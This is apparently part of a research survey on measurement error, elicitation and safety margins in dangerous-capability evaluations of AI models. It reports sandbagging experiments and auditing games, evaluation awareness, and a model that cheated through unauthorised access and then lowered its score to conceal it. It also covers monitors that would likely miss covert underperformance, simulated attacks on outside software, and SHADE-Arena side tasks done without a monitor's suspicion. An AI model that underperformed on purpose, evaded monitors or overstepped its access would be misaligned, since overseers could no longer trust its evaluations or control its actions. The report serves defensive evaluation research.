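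Even a wide interval can leave out some of the uncertainty. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, and warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to such statistical choices as AI models exhausted the tasks. METR's analysis also treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for their uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it is more certain than the horizons themselves. This is more reassuring for someone forecasting AI progress than for a developer applying a red line, because the red line depends on how capable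 the model is now.

### Trials with human volunteers

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory published so far. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group each sample came from.

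The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been the higher one. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the AI model reducing novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be without AI.

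The difference was not statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced it if AI made no difference. Whether such a result is evidence of no effect depends on the trial's power, its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of people without AI completed them. At that rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion to about 12%, so it would have missed a real effect of that size nearly two times out of three. By the usual formula, 80% power would have required more than 300 people per group.

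Suppose a developer had set its cutoff at a doubling of novices' success. This trial could not show that the models were below the cutoff, because the interval includes 2. The whole interval would have to lie below 2, which is a much stricter requirement than failing to find a significant difference. Who has to meet that requirement depends on where a policy places the burden of proof.

Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on individual tasks and intermediate steps. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the other group. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that AI helped. They devised the pooled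 analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, the count of nine completions leaves out partial progress, which suggests a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

Trials on a computer are easier to run than laboratory trials and give clearer results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Someone who had seen only this study would expect AI to help novices a great deal in the laboratory.

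### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate can also be defined in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used these answers to estimate what would happen if a model tried each of the four variants four times: how often it would succeed at least once, and how often it would succeed every time.

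| Model | Correct on a single try | At least 1 of 16 tries correct | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% (±7.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% (±6.7) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% (±6.0) |

The models differ greatly in whether they succeed reliably, though hardly at all in whether they can succeed. These questions are harmless, but the same distinction applies to dangerous tasks. If a capability threshold doesn't include either standard, testers have to choose one.

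The choice should depend on what failure costs the person misusing the model. Someone attacking software can often run an exploit, see at once whether it worked, and try again. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator who made 20 attempts at the same task would see nothing but failures 36% of the time. For a red line on cyberattacks, then, a rare success may be what matters, and testers need at least as many attempts as a patient attacker would make. (An attacker who sets off an alarm with the first failure is in a different position.)

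A novice following laboratory instructions needs reliable advice more than an expert does. A wrong step may waste days, and the novice may not recognise it as wrong. If a procedure has ten steps and the model's advice is right 90% of the time at each, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Scoring the model on the best of several answers would overstate its usefulness to a novice who can't tell which answer is best. An expert could tell, so the same model may cross a red line defined by how much it helps experts without crossing one defined by how much it helps novices.

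Retrying also helps only when the result varies from one try to the next. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been spread evenly over all the questions, a 97.8% success rate would have produced 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its failures were concentrated on certain questions. METR saw a similar pattern on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt can therefore succeed on fewer than half of the failed tasks even when the average success rate is 50%. Testers need separate results for each task to know how much retrying would help.

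Some evaluators state the success rate they use to define a model's capability. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from a company that tests models for security risks, proposes fixing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and taking the hardest level of task at which the model still reaches it. METR reports time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. A model will look more capable at 10% than at 80%, so a cutoff expressed in hours or difficulty levels means little without the success rate. Very high or very low success rates are also harder to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. At the low end, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on a task has a 53% chance of failing all six of METR's usual runs.

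### When the test measures something else

Using more questions, runs or volunteers reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct bias or make up for a poor choice of test. A test is valid if it measures the capability it is supposed to measure, and a confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about validity.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. Testers want to know whether a model can discover new flaws in software, so they give it a flawed program and ask it to retrieve a secret that can be reached only by exploiting the flaw. The model may remember the solution if the program was in its training data, or find someone else's description of the flaw if it can search the internet. In both cases a high score shows that the model can use known flaws, not that it can discover new ones. Cutting off internet access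 stops the model from looking up the flaw but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online.

This gap appears to be large for current models. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, but METR says that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar result on Epoch's own work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of its benchmark index.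 A red line on automating AI research would therefore look much closer if judged by the index than by how well models do this work.

These examples suggest that easily graded tests overstate what models can do, but tests could also understate it. A written exam could miss a danger if, for instance, a model were poor at recalling facts but very good at guiding someone through a procedure by looking at photographs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also questions the scale itself. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin set as a fixed multiple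 of human time would give very different amounts of protection at different points on the scale.

The two novice trials show the trade-off between precision and validity. With ten times as many participants, the computer-based study could have narrowed its interval from 2.63–6.87 to roughly 3.6–4.8, but its participants would still have been answering questions on a screen. Hong and colleagues tested something much closer to the act that the thresholds describe, though they still supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Their more realistic trial took eight weeks of laboratory time and produced nine completions from which to estimate the effect.

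## Weak elicitation and sandbagging

A model's score may be far below what the model can do, even if testers measure the score precisely. One possible reason is under-elicitation, where testers do too little to draw out the model's ability. Another is sandbagging, where the model performs below its ability in the test, even when testers use methods that usually work. Both add to *b*, the downward bias in the score model, so they mainly cause misses, and repeating the same test doesn't remove either.

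If testers have under-elicited a model, it does better when they use a better elicitation method. But a sandbagging model may deliberately underperform with that method too, and its low score can look the same as one caused by a lack of capability.

### What better elicitation adds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that an evaluation can establish only a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or more training, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the limit of what it can do. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. After other researchers built new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the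 same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

That result is from 2024. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less scaffolding because companies would train them directly on multi-step tasks, but they called this very uncertain.

Two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, suggest that prompting alone can still make a large difference. Both use SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a long task together with a harmful side task and measures how often the model completes the side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview put this rate at roughly 4–5% when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, which Anthropic took to be close to the most that prompting could achieve. By September, Anthropic had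 run an automated search for better prompts, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos Preview now matched the new model's 16–17%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had also changed the monitor and now reported each model's best run, which favours lucky runs.

More computing time usually helps, but not on every test. In the April results, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on SHADE-Arena fell to zero at maximum effort, because its longer reasoning kept mentioning the side task and the monitor detected this. Testers therefore need to try several budgets and keep the best result. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, even that result understates what the model can do. If each doubling of computing time adds 3 points, an attacker who uses eight times as much as the testers gains another 9 points, slightly more than the bias that raised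 the miss rate at 65 from 16% to 73% in the earlier example.

Refusals are a more ordinary cause of low scores. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal to answer a question about pathogens counts as a wrong answer. Anthropic runs its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model without that training. OpenAI has counted refusals as successes, deliberately producing a high score and accepting some false alarms.

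### How hard testers should try

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart's standard is that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has an advantage because it can remove the model's refusals and train it on the dangerous task, while outsiders can only send prompts. The developer loses this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or if it publishes them. The effort needed also depends on which attackers the threshold concerns. Evaluators can probably outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a state with its own specialists.

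Attackers also have more time than evaluators, so they can use tools and models that appear after the evaluation. For example, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) took four models with published weights and trained them further on harmless chemistry answers from a stronger commercial model. On a set of chemical weapons tasks, this closed between 24.7% and 38.8% of the gap between the weaker models and the stronger one. Training on textbooks, or on the weaker models' own answers, produced little or no improvement. A developer who had tried only those methods before release would have concluded that further training added almost no danger.

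*b* can therefore grow while the model stays the same. A score of 55 might be accurate for what attackers can do this year and 8 points too low for what they can do in two years. A company that hosts its model can retest it with newer methods and restrict access, but one that has published the weights can't withdraw them, so it has to allow for later methods in its first evaluation.

Elicitation can also overstate the risk, because testers with enough specialised training data could teach a model the dangerous skill instead of revealing it. The result is still a fair estimate if the attackers the threshold describes could obtain the same data and computing power, but it is a false alarm if only the developer could.

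None of this tells testers when they can stop looking for risks from a model acting on its own. Those risks are limited by the capabilities the model itself can use, which may exceed what human testers have managed to elicit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a specific harmful capability, and calls for more efficient ways to infer that a model has a rare or suppressed one.

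### Auditors against hidden underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways sandbagging could arise, not all of which involve scheming by the model. A model might underperform strategically to avoid the safeguards that a high score would bring. Training might instil sandbagging by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only suppresses it. A dishonest developer might also build it in to deceive evaluators.

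Developers can also limit a model for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards that limited the model's help with developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that these were silent, whereas the company's biology and cybersecurity safeguards tell users when a weaker model has taken over. Silent limits could lead an outside tester to underestimate the model.

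Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one test, and the red team kept a way to restore their performance to prove they had the ability. The other three performed normally, though two had harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. A separate team of three or four auditors had to say which models were sandbagging. They had 160 hours in which they couldn't train the models, then 80 more in which they could. To be correct, their confidence that a model was sandbagging had to be at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a normal one.

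| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence in sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Normal | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Normal | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Normal | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident anyone should deploy. (Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the rules, so the percentages matter less than the verdicts.)

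Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Prompting failed because the normal models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task. Expectations also misled the auditors about Yew, a small, weak model that the red team had padded to look larger. They mistook its real limitations for concealment.

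A more promising method was the probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but double negatives also set them off in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them. Later work supports that caution. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on models trained to conceal something, including one that underperformed on maths questions in English. For the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) fell from 0.81–0.85 on models told to lie to 0.50–0.65 on those trained to lie. The fourth, which reads the reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the concealment.

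Cooney and colleagues also question experiments like the auditing game. They found little evidence that many existing test models, often built on the same base model as Cedar and Oak, believe the opposite of what they say. If such a model has only learned to give worse answers, it may not be lying, so a lie detector may have nothing to find. Taylor and colleagues accept that their models may have no concept of themselves as underperforming, and that this could make real sandbagging easier to detect than their models' sandbagging.

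The game was too small to show how often audits miss sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates because they made only ten models, including those for an easier practice round, and had one team of auditors. In each phase of the main game, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, and a 95% interval for one success in two attempts runs from about 1% to 99%.

### Training as a remedy for both

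In the second phase, the auditors trained some of the models on a single correct demonstration of a test question and then gave them the rest of the test. This restored Cedar's full performance, which is how the auditors caught it sandbagging. They ran out of time before training Yew on any task or Oak on the one task where it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on that task, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

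Only 13 of those points were hidden ability, judging by how much Oak improved when the red team restored that ability directly. Without the sandbagging, a tester would still have underestimated Oak by about 22 points. A single demonstration corrected for both sandbagging and weak elicitation, and the tester didn't need to distinguish between them.

The same training sometimes raised the scores of normal models. Baobab gained 10 points on a science exam, and the auditors' trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. These gains are false positives for someone trying to detect sandbagging, but mostly not for someone applying a red line. If a little training adds 10 points to an honest model's score, the first score was too low, and an attacker who can train the model may get those points too. A developer can therefore compare the score after training with the cutoff without determining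 why the first score was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend putting the removal of sandbagging ahead of its detection, but they still want detection, because a company that finds real concealment has a much bigger problem than one inaccurate test score.

Some gains from training are misleading. Training on one won game of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect record, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. A capability test with predictable answers could produce a false alarm in the same way.

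A more serious limitation for red lines is that the remedy needs a correct demonstration of the task. Neither training Oak on other tasks nor training it to stop refusing requests improved its performance on the task it was sandbagging. Testers can write out the answer to an exam question, but they may have no correct solution to an open-ended research project. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has discovered, which is the kind of capability the highest cybersecurity thresholds describe.

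Testers who can recognise a good result but can't produce one could use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires the model to succeed sometimes. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies models that hold back so consistently during this training, including in a simulated biosecurity evaluation, that there are no successes to strengthen. Taylor and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a model performs well whenever it detects training but keeps underperforming elsewhere. Their sandbagging models did not have this strategy, so one demonstration may work less well on a model that does.

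Developers don't always use task-specific training to counter sandbagging. In its April system card, Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of sandbagging remained in its tests of Mythos Preview's covert abilities because it had done no training specific to those tasks.

### Recognising a test

A model can underperform selectively in tests only if something distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Developers' figures from 2026 show that current models often notice the difference. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognized tests, both in its reasoning and, using a tool that translates internal activity into text, in thoughts it didn't express. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts only cases where the model mentions being tested in its reasoning. It includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

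| Model | Setting | How often the model showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Simulated conversations in a behavioural audit | 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Real coding work inside Anthropic | About 0.3% of turns |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 2.8% of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same replayed tasks | 9.6% of tasks |
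| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests | 41.1% at very high reasoning effort, 50.6% at maximum |

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) stresses that counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely separates evaluations from real use.

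A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. All the settings in the table concern conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or oversteps its instructions, and people who test conduct try to make the situation look real. A virology exam is openly a test. Models don't do badly on every benchmark, as they would if recognising a test were enough to lower their scores.

Altering models' awareness of being tested has had modest measured effects on their behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still behaved better than an unmodified Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments, whose results are mixed. In one, adding or removing thoughts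 about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, the same kind of intervention had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

Awareness of being tested can also bias a test upwards. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions have no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem with Astra, which attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced it. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

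### Sandbagging that nobody trained or prompted

Anthropic searches the transcripts of its own dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging. For Mythos Preview, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious. Most had other explanations. In four, the model had found a way to cheat but gave an honest, lower-scoring answer instead, and one was a plain refusal. The researcher classed only one case as possible sandbagging. In that case, the model had reached the answers through access it wasn't meant to use, then submitted a less accurate result than it could have because it reasoned that a near-perfect one would look suspicious. It said it wanted to hide the cheating, not to seem less capable, and its score was still unfairly good.

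In September Anthropic repeated the exercise on 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. If the grader recognises every case, finding none in 800 transcripts means the true rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but if it recognises only one case in ten, that limit rises to nearly 4%. Nobody knows which recognition rate is closer to the truth. Anthropic calls the check lightweight, and it relies on reading transcripts, which is also how Cedar was cleared.

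OpenAI's results give more reason to doubt that monitors can catch sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model did so without alerting monitors built to detect this. OpenAI admitted that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to the newsletter Transformer. Astra is also much better than its predecessors at following instructions about the content of its own reasoning. It did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so monitors should still have a chance of catching sandbagging that takes a lot of reasoning to do convincingly.

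Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told readers that he is "very worried" Astra is already sandbagging on safety-related tasks. His opinion is informed, but it concerns help with safety work rather than dangerous-capability tests, and Transformer's report gives no measurement to support it. The only direct evidence of unprompted sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests is therefore one ambiguous transcript. This record is weak evidence that such sandbagging happens and only somewhat better evidence that it doesn't, because a model that sandbagged well would leave much the same record.

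### A bias that depends on the line

The simplest version of the score model treats *b* as a fixed number. Under-elicitation alone could make *b* grow with capability, because a more capable model may have more abilities that testers don't know how to draw out. Suppose *b* is 8 at the threshold of 60 and grows by half a point with every further point of capability. The average score then rises only half as fast as capability. If *b* grew by a full point instead, the average score would stop rising, and a model far past the threshold would be no easier to catch than one just over it.

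Sandbagging could produce exactly that. Anthropic explains its concern by noting that a model which shows a dangerous capability could trigger major new safeguards that limit its actions. Any motive to underperform therefore comes from the rule itself, and a model with that motive would need only to stay under the cutoff. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models adjusted their performance to approximate less capable systems. If a model holds its average score a distance *d* below the cutoff, then

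P(trigger) = Φ(−*d* / σ)

and its true capability θ drops out of the formula. The table uses the earlier cutoff of 60 and random error of 5 points.

| True capability θ | P(trigger), *b* fixed at 8 | P(trigger), *b* growing from 8 | P(trigger), score held 5 below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| 65 | 27% | 14% | 16% |
| 70 | 66% | 27% | 16% |
| 80 | 99% | 66% | 16% |
| 90 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 16% |

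Nobody has observed the case in the last column in a real evaluation. It requires a model that has a motive to score below the cutoff, recognises the test, knows roughly where the cutoff is and can control its score. The evidence for these conditions ranges from strong for recognition to very thin for motive. If they did hold, lowering the cutoff wouldn't help once the model learned of the change, because the model would lower its score too. Keeping the cutoff secret might help, and so might training the model on a correct demonstration before measuring its score.

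Better elicitation also lets testers measure part of *b*. If training raises a model's score by 35 points, as it did for Oak, the first score was at least that far below what the model can do with such training. But the gain shows only how much bias the testers have removed. A developer that sets its cutoff below the threshold to allow for the remaining bias has to estimate that bias without having measured it.

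## Safety margins below the red line

A safety margin is the distance between the capability threshold and a lower cutoff at which evaluators trigger the rule. It allows for random error, because a dangerous model can score low by chance, and for bias, because weak elicitation or sandbagging can lower the average score. It also allows for capability gained after the test, through further training or because people find better ways to use the model. Evaluators can measure random error fairly well by repeating a test with new tasks, but they have to estimate the remaining bias from incomplete evidence and forecast the later gains.

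### The arithmetic of a margin

In the running example, the threshold *T* is 60, the random error σ is 5, and the evaluators assume a bias *b* of 8. Let *g* be the number of points a model may gain before its next test. To miss only 5% of the models that will just reach the threshold, the evaluators need a cutoff of

*c* = *T* − *b* − *g* − 1.645σ

The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. If the evaluators expect no later gains, the margin is 8 points for bias plus 8.2 for random error, and the cutoff is about 43.8.

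The table shows the effect of allowing for some of these factors and ignoring others. In every row, the true bias is 8 and models gain 6 points after the test, so a model at 54 today will reach 60 before anyone tests it again.

| What the margin covers | Cutoff | Misses at 60 | Misses at 54, rising to 60 | False alarms at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 95% | 99.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Random error | 51.8 | 48% | 88% | 2.5% |
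| Random error and bias | 43.8 | 5% | 33% | 36% |
| All three | 37.8 | 0.2% | 5% | 80% |

A model at 50 would still be harmless after gaining 6 points, but the full margin stops it four times out of five. The cutoff of 43.8 stops it about a third of the time and limits the miss rate for models at the threshold to 5%.

That 5% holds only if the assumed bias is right. If the true bias is 15, the same cutoff misses about 40% of models at 60 and 11% of models at 65. Evaluators couldn't detect the mistake from the scores alone, because a model at 60 would average 45 on the test, which is what they would expect from a harmless model at 53. Overestimating the bias causes false alarms. If the testers had drawn out everything the model could do, so that the true bias was zero, a cutoff of 43.8 would flag 89% of models at 50. A developer that improves its elicitation should therefore re-estimate the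 bias and may be able to raise its cutoff.

Evaluators can also widen the margin to account for uncertainty about the bias. Suppose they estimate the bias at 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The two uncertainties combine to √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, and the cutoff drops to 41.5. If the bias is actually 15, they now miss 24% of models at the threshold instead of 40%. If it is 8, they flag 54% of models with a true score of 50. But the standard deviation of 4 is also a guess, and evaluators who are overconfident in their estimate of the bias will probably also make its standard deviation too small.

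### Guard bands in metrology

Inspectors in other industries have used such margins for decades. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), better known as JCGM 106, is the international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a specification. It distinguishes a *tolerance limit*, which applies to the true value, from an *acceptance limit*, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is a *guard band*. For a red line, the tolerance limit is the threshold, the acceptance limit is the cutoff, and the guard band is the margin.

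One of the guide's examples is a limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water. If the measurement has a standard uncertainty of 1 nanogram, an inspector using a guard band of two standard uncertainties accepts only samples that measure 8 or less. A sample measured at exactly 8 has a 2.3% chance of being over 10. An ISO standard makes a guard band of this width the default for showing that a product meets its specification.

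This 2.3% is the chance that an item is bad given its measurement, whereas the 5% in the AI example is the chance that a model passes given that its capability is at the threshold. The two calculations match only if the inspector knew almost nothing about the item before measuring it.

The guide calls the probability of accepting a bad item the *consumer's risk* and the probability of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*. For a red line, these are the risks of a miss and of a false alarm. The guide leaves the choice of limit to others, as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. A buyer and a seller can negotiate the limit in trade, but an AI developer usually chooses it. The developer also bears much of the burden of a false alarm, while a miss can harm people who had no part in the decision.

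Guard bands can also lie above the limit. With a radar that has 2% uncertainty, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding need a reading of about 107 km/h in a 100 km/h zone. The choice of side depends on who has to prove what. A developer who applied the police rule to a red line would release every model that wasn't clearly dangerous.

OIML's guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant bias they know of, so the guard band covers only the remaining uncertainty. Inspectors can find many biases by measuring something whose value they already know. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory testing for a banned steroid in livestock adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and then measures them. AI evaluators have no model whose true capability they know. The nearest equivalent is the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues,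 whose red team knew roughly how much ability it had hidden, though the game covers only the kind of concealment that the red team thought to build in.

Guard bands also become impractical when the measurement is poor. The guide considers a product with an upper and a lower limit, measured with a standard uncertainty of a quarter of the distance between them. An inspector who wants 95% confidence can then accept only readings in the middle tenth of the permitted range. In the AI example, if σ were 15 instead of 5, the cutoff for a 5% miss rate would fall to 27.3, and 84% of models at 50 would set off a false alarm.

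### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety margin. Anthropic designed its evaluations to trigger at one-sixth of the "effective compute" at the level of concern. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic promised to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

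The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval. In the worst case, a model would score just below the cutoff and then grow fourfold before the next test, leaving it a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold. Most of the buffer therefore covered growth between tests, and only that factor of 1.5 was left for errors in the evaluations and for training that continued while they ran.

However, Anthropic's tests didn't measure effective compute. For autonomous abilities, the cutoff was passing half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass. Anthropic described 50% as a conservative figure chosen to implement the buffer. Checking that this cutoff gave a sixfold buffer would have required knowing how the pass rate rises with compute up to the threshold, which no model had reached.

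The policy also covered tests that overestimated or underestimated the danger. If an alarm came before the necessary safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had left a buffer of more than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous, it would write new tests and formally update the policy before resuming. If it found it had under-elicited a model already on the market, it would stop offering the model to new customers. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

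In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the figure for its buffer. It still hoped to set a precise buffer, but wrote that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large it should be. The new policy required a case that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold, meaning unlikely to reach it without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Anthropic still wanted a margin for later gains in case someone stole the model or customers fine-tuned it in the months after testing. It called the size of these effects very difficult to estimate and asked its staff for informal forecasts instead.

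The same revision lengthened the interval for improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A longer interval calls for a wider margin, other things being equal. The commentary *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* accepted six months for now, but argued that once models came closer to danger and progress sped up, people should be uncomfortable relying on a buffer and months-old results instead of testing the final model. It acknowledged that testing just before release is expensive and tempts companies to rush.

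Anthropic had good reason to doubt its number, since nobody had shown that half the tasks corresponded to a factor of six. But after Anthropic removed it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still had to decide how far below the threshold was far enough. An outsider could have argued that a factor of six was too small for a fourfold testing interval, but it is much harder to challenge "sufficiently" in that way.

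### Alert levels at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has used warning levels without publishing numbers for them from the start. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further work or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. Those tests would make an alarm less disruptive, but because they follow an alarm, they wouldn't catch a model that had reached the warning level without triggering one.

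Google's current framework sets alert thresholds below the critical levels mainly to allow for growth between full assessments. Google calls this gap a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. The size of the buffer needed depends on the pace of progress. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it roughly triples in six months. A developer that tests a new generation twice a year would then have to set its alert threshold at about a third of the critical time horizon to allow for growth alone. If the doubling time fell to two months, the threshold would have to be an eighth of the critical time horizon.

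Google also explains why its threshold for speeding up AI research may need less allowance for bias than others. Attackers may try much harder to get a model to help with weapons than Google does in its tests, so Google wants those tests to be conservative. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff to speed up AI research with its models, so it can also look at how much the models already speed up its own work. This is a sensible way to reduce the bias, but Google could still underestimate a model its researchers haven't yet learned to use well.

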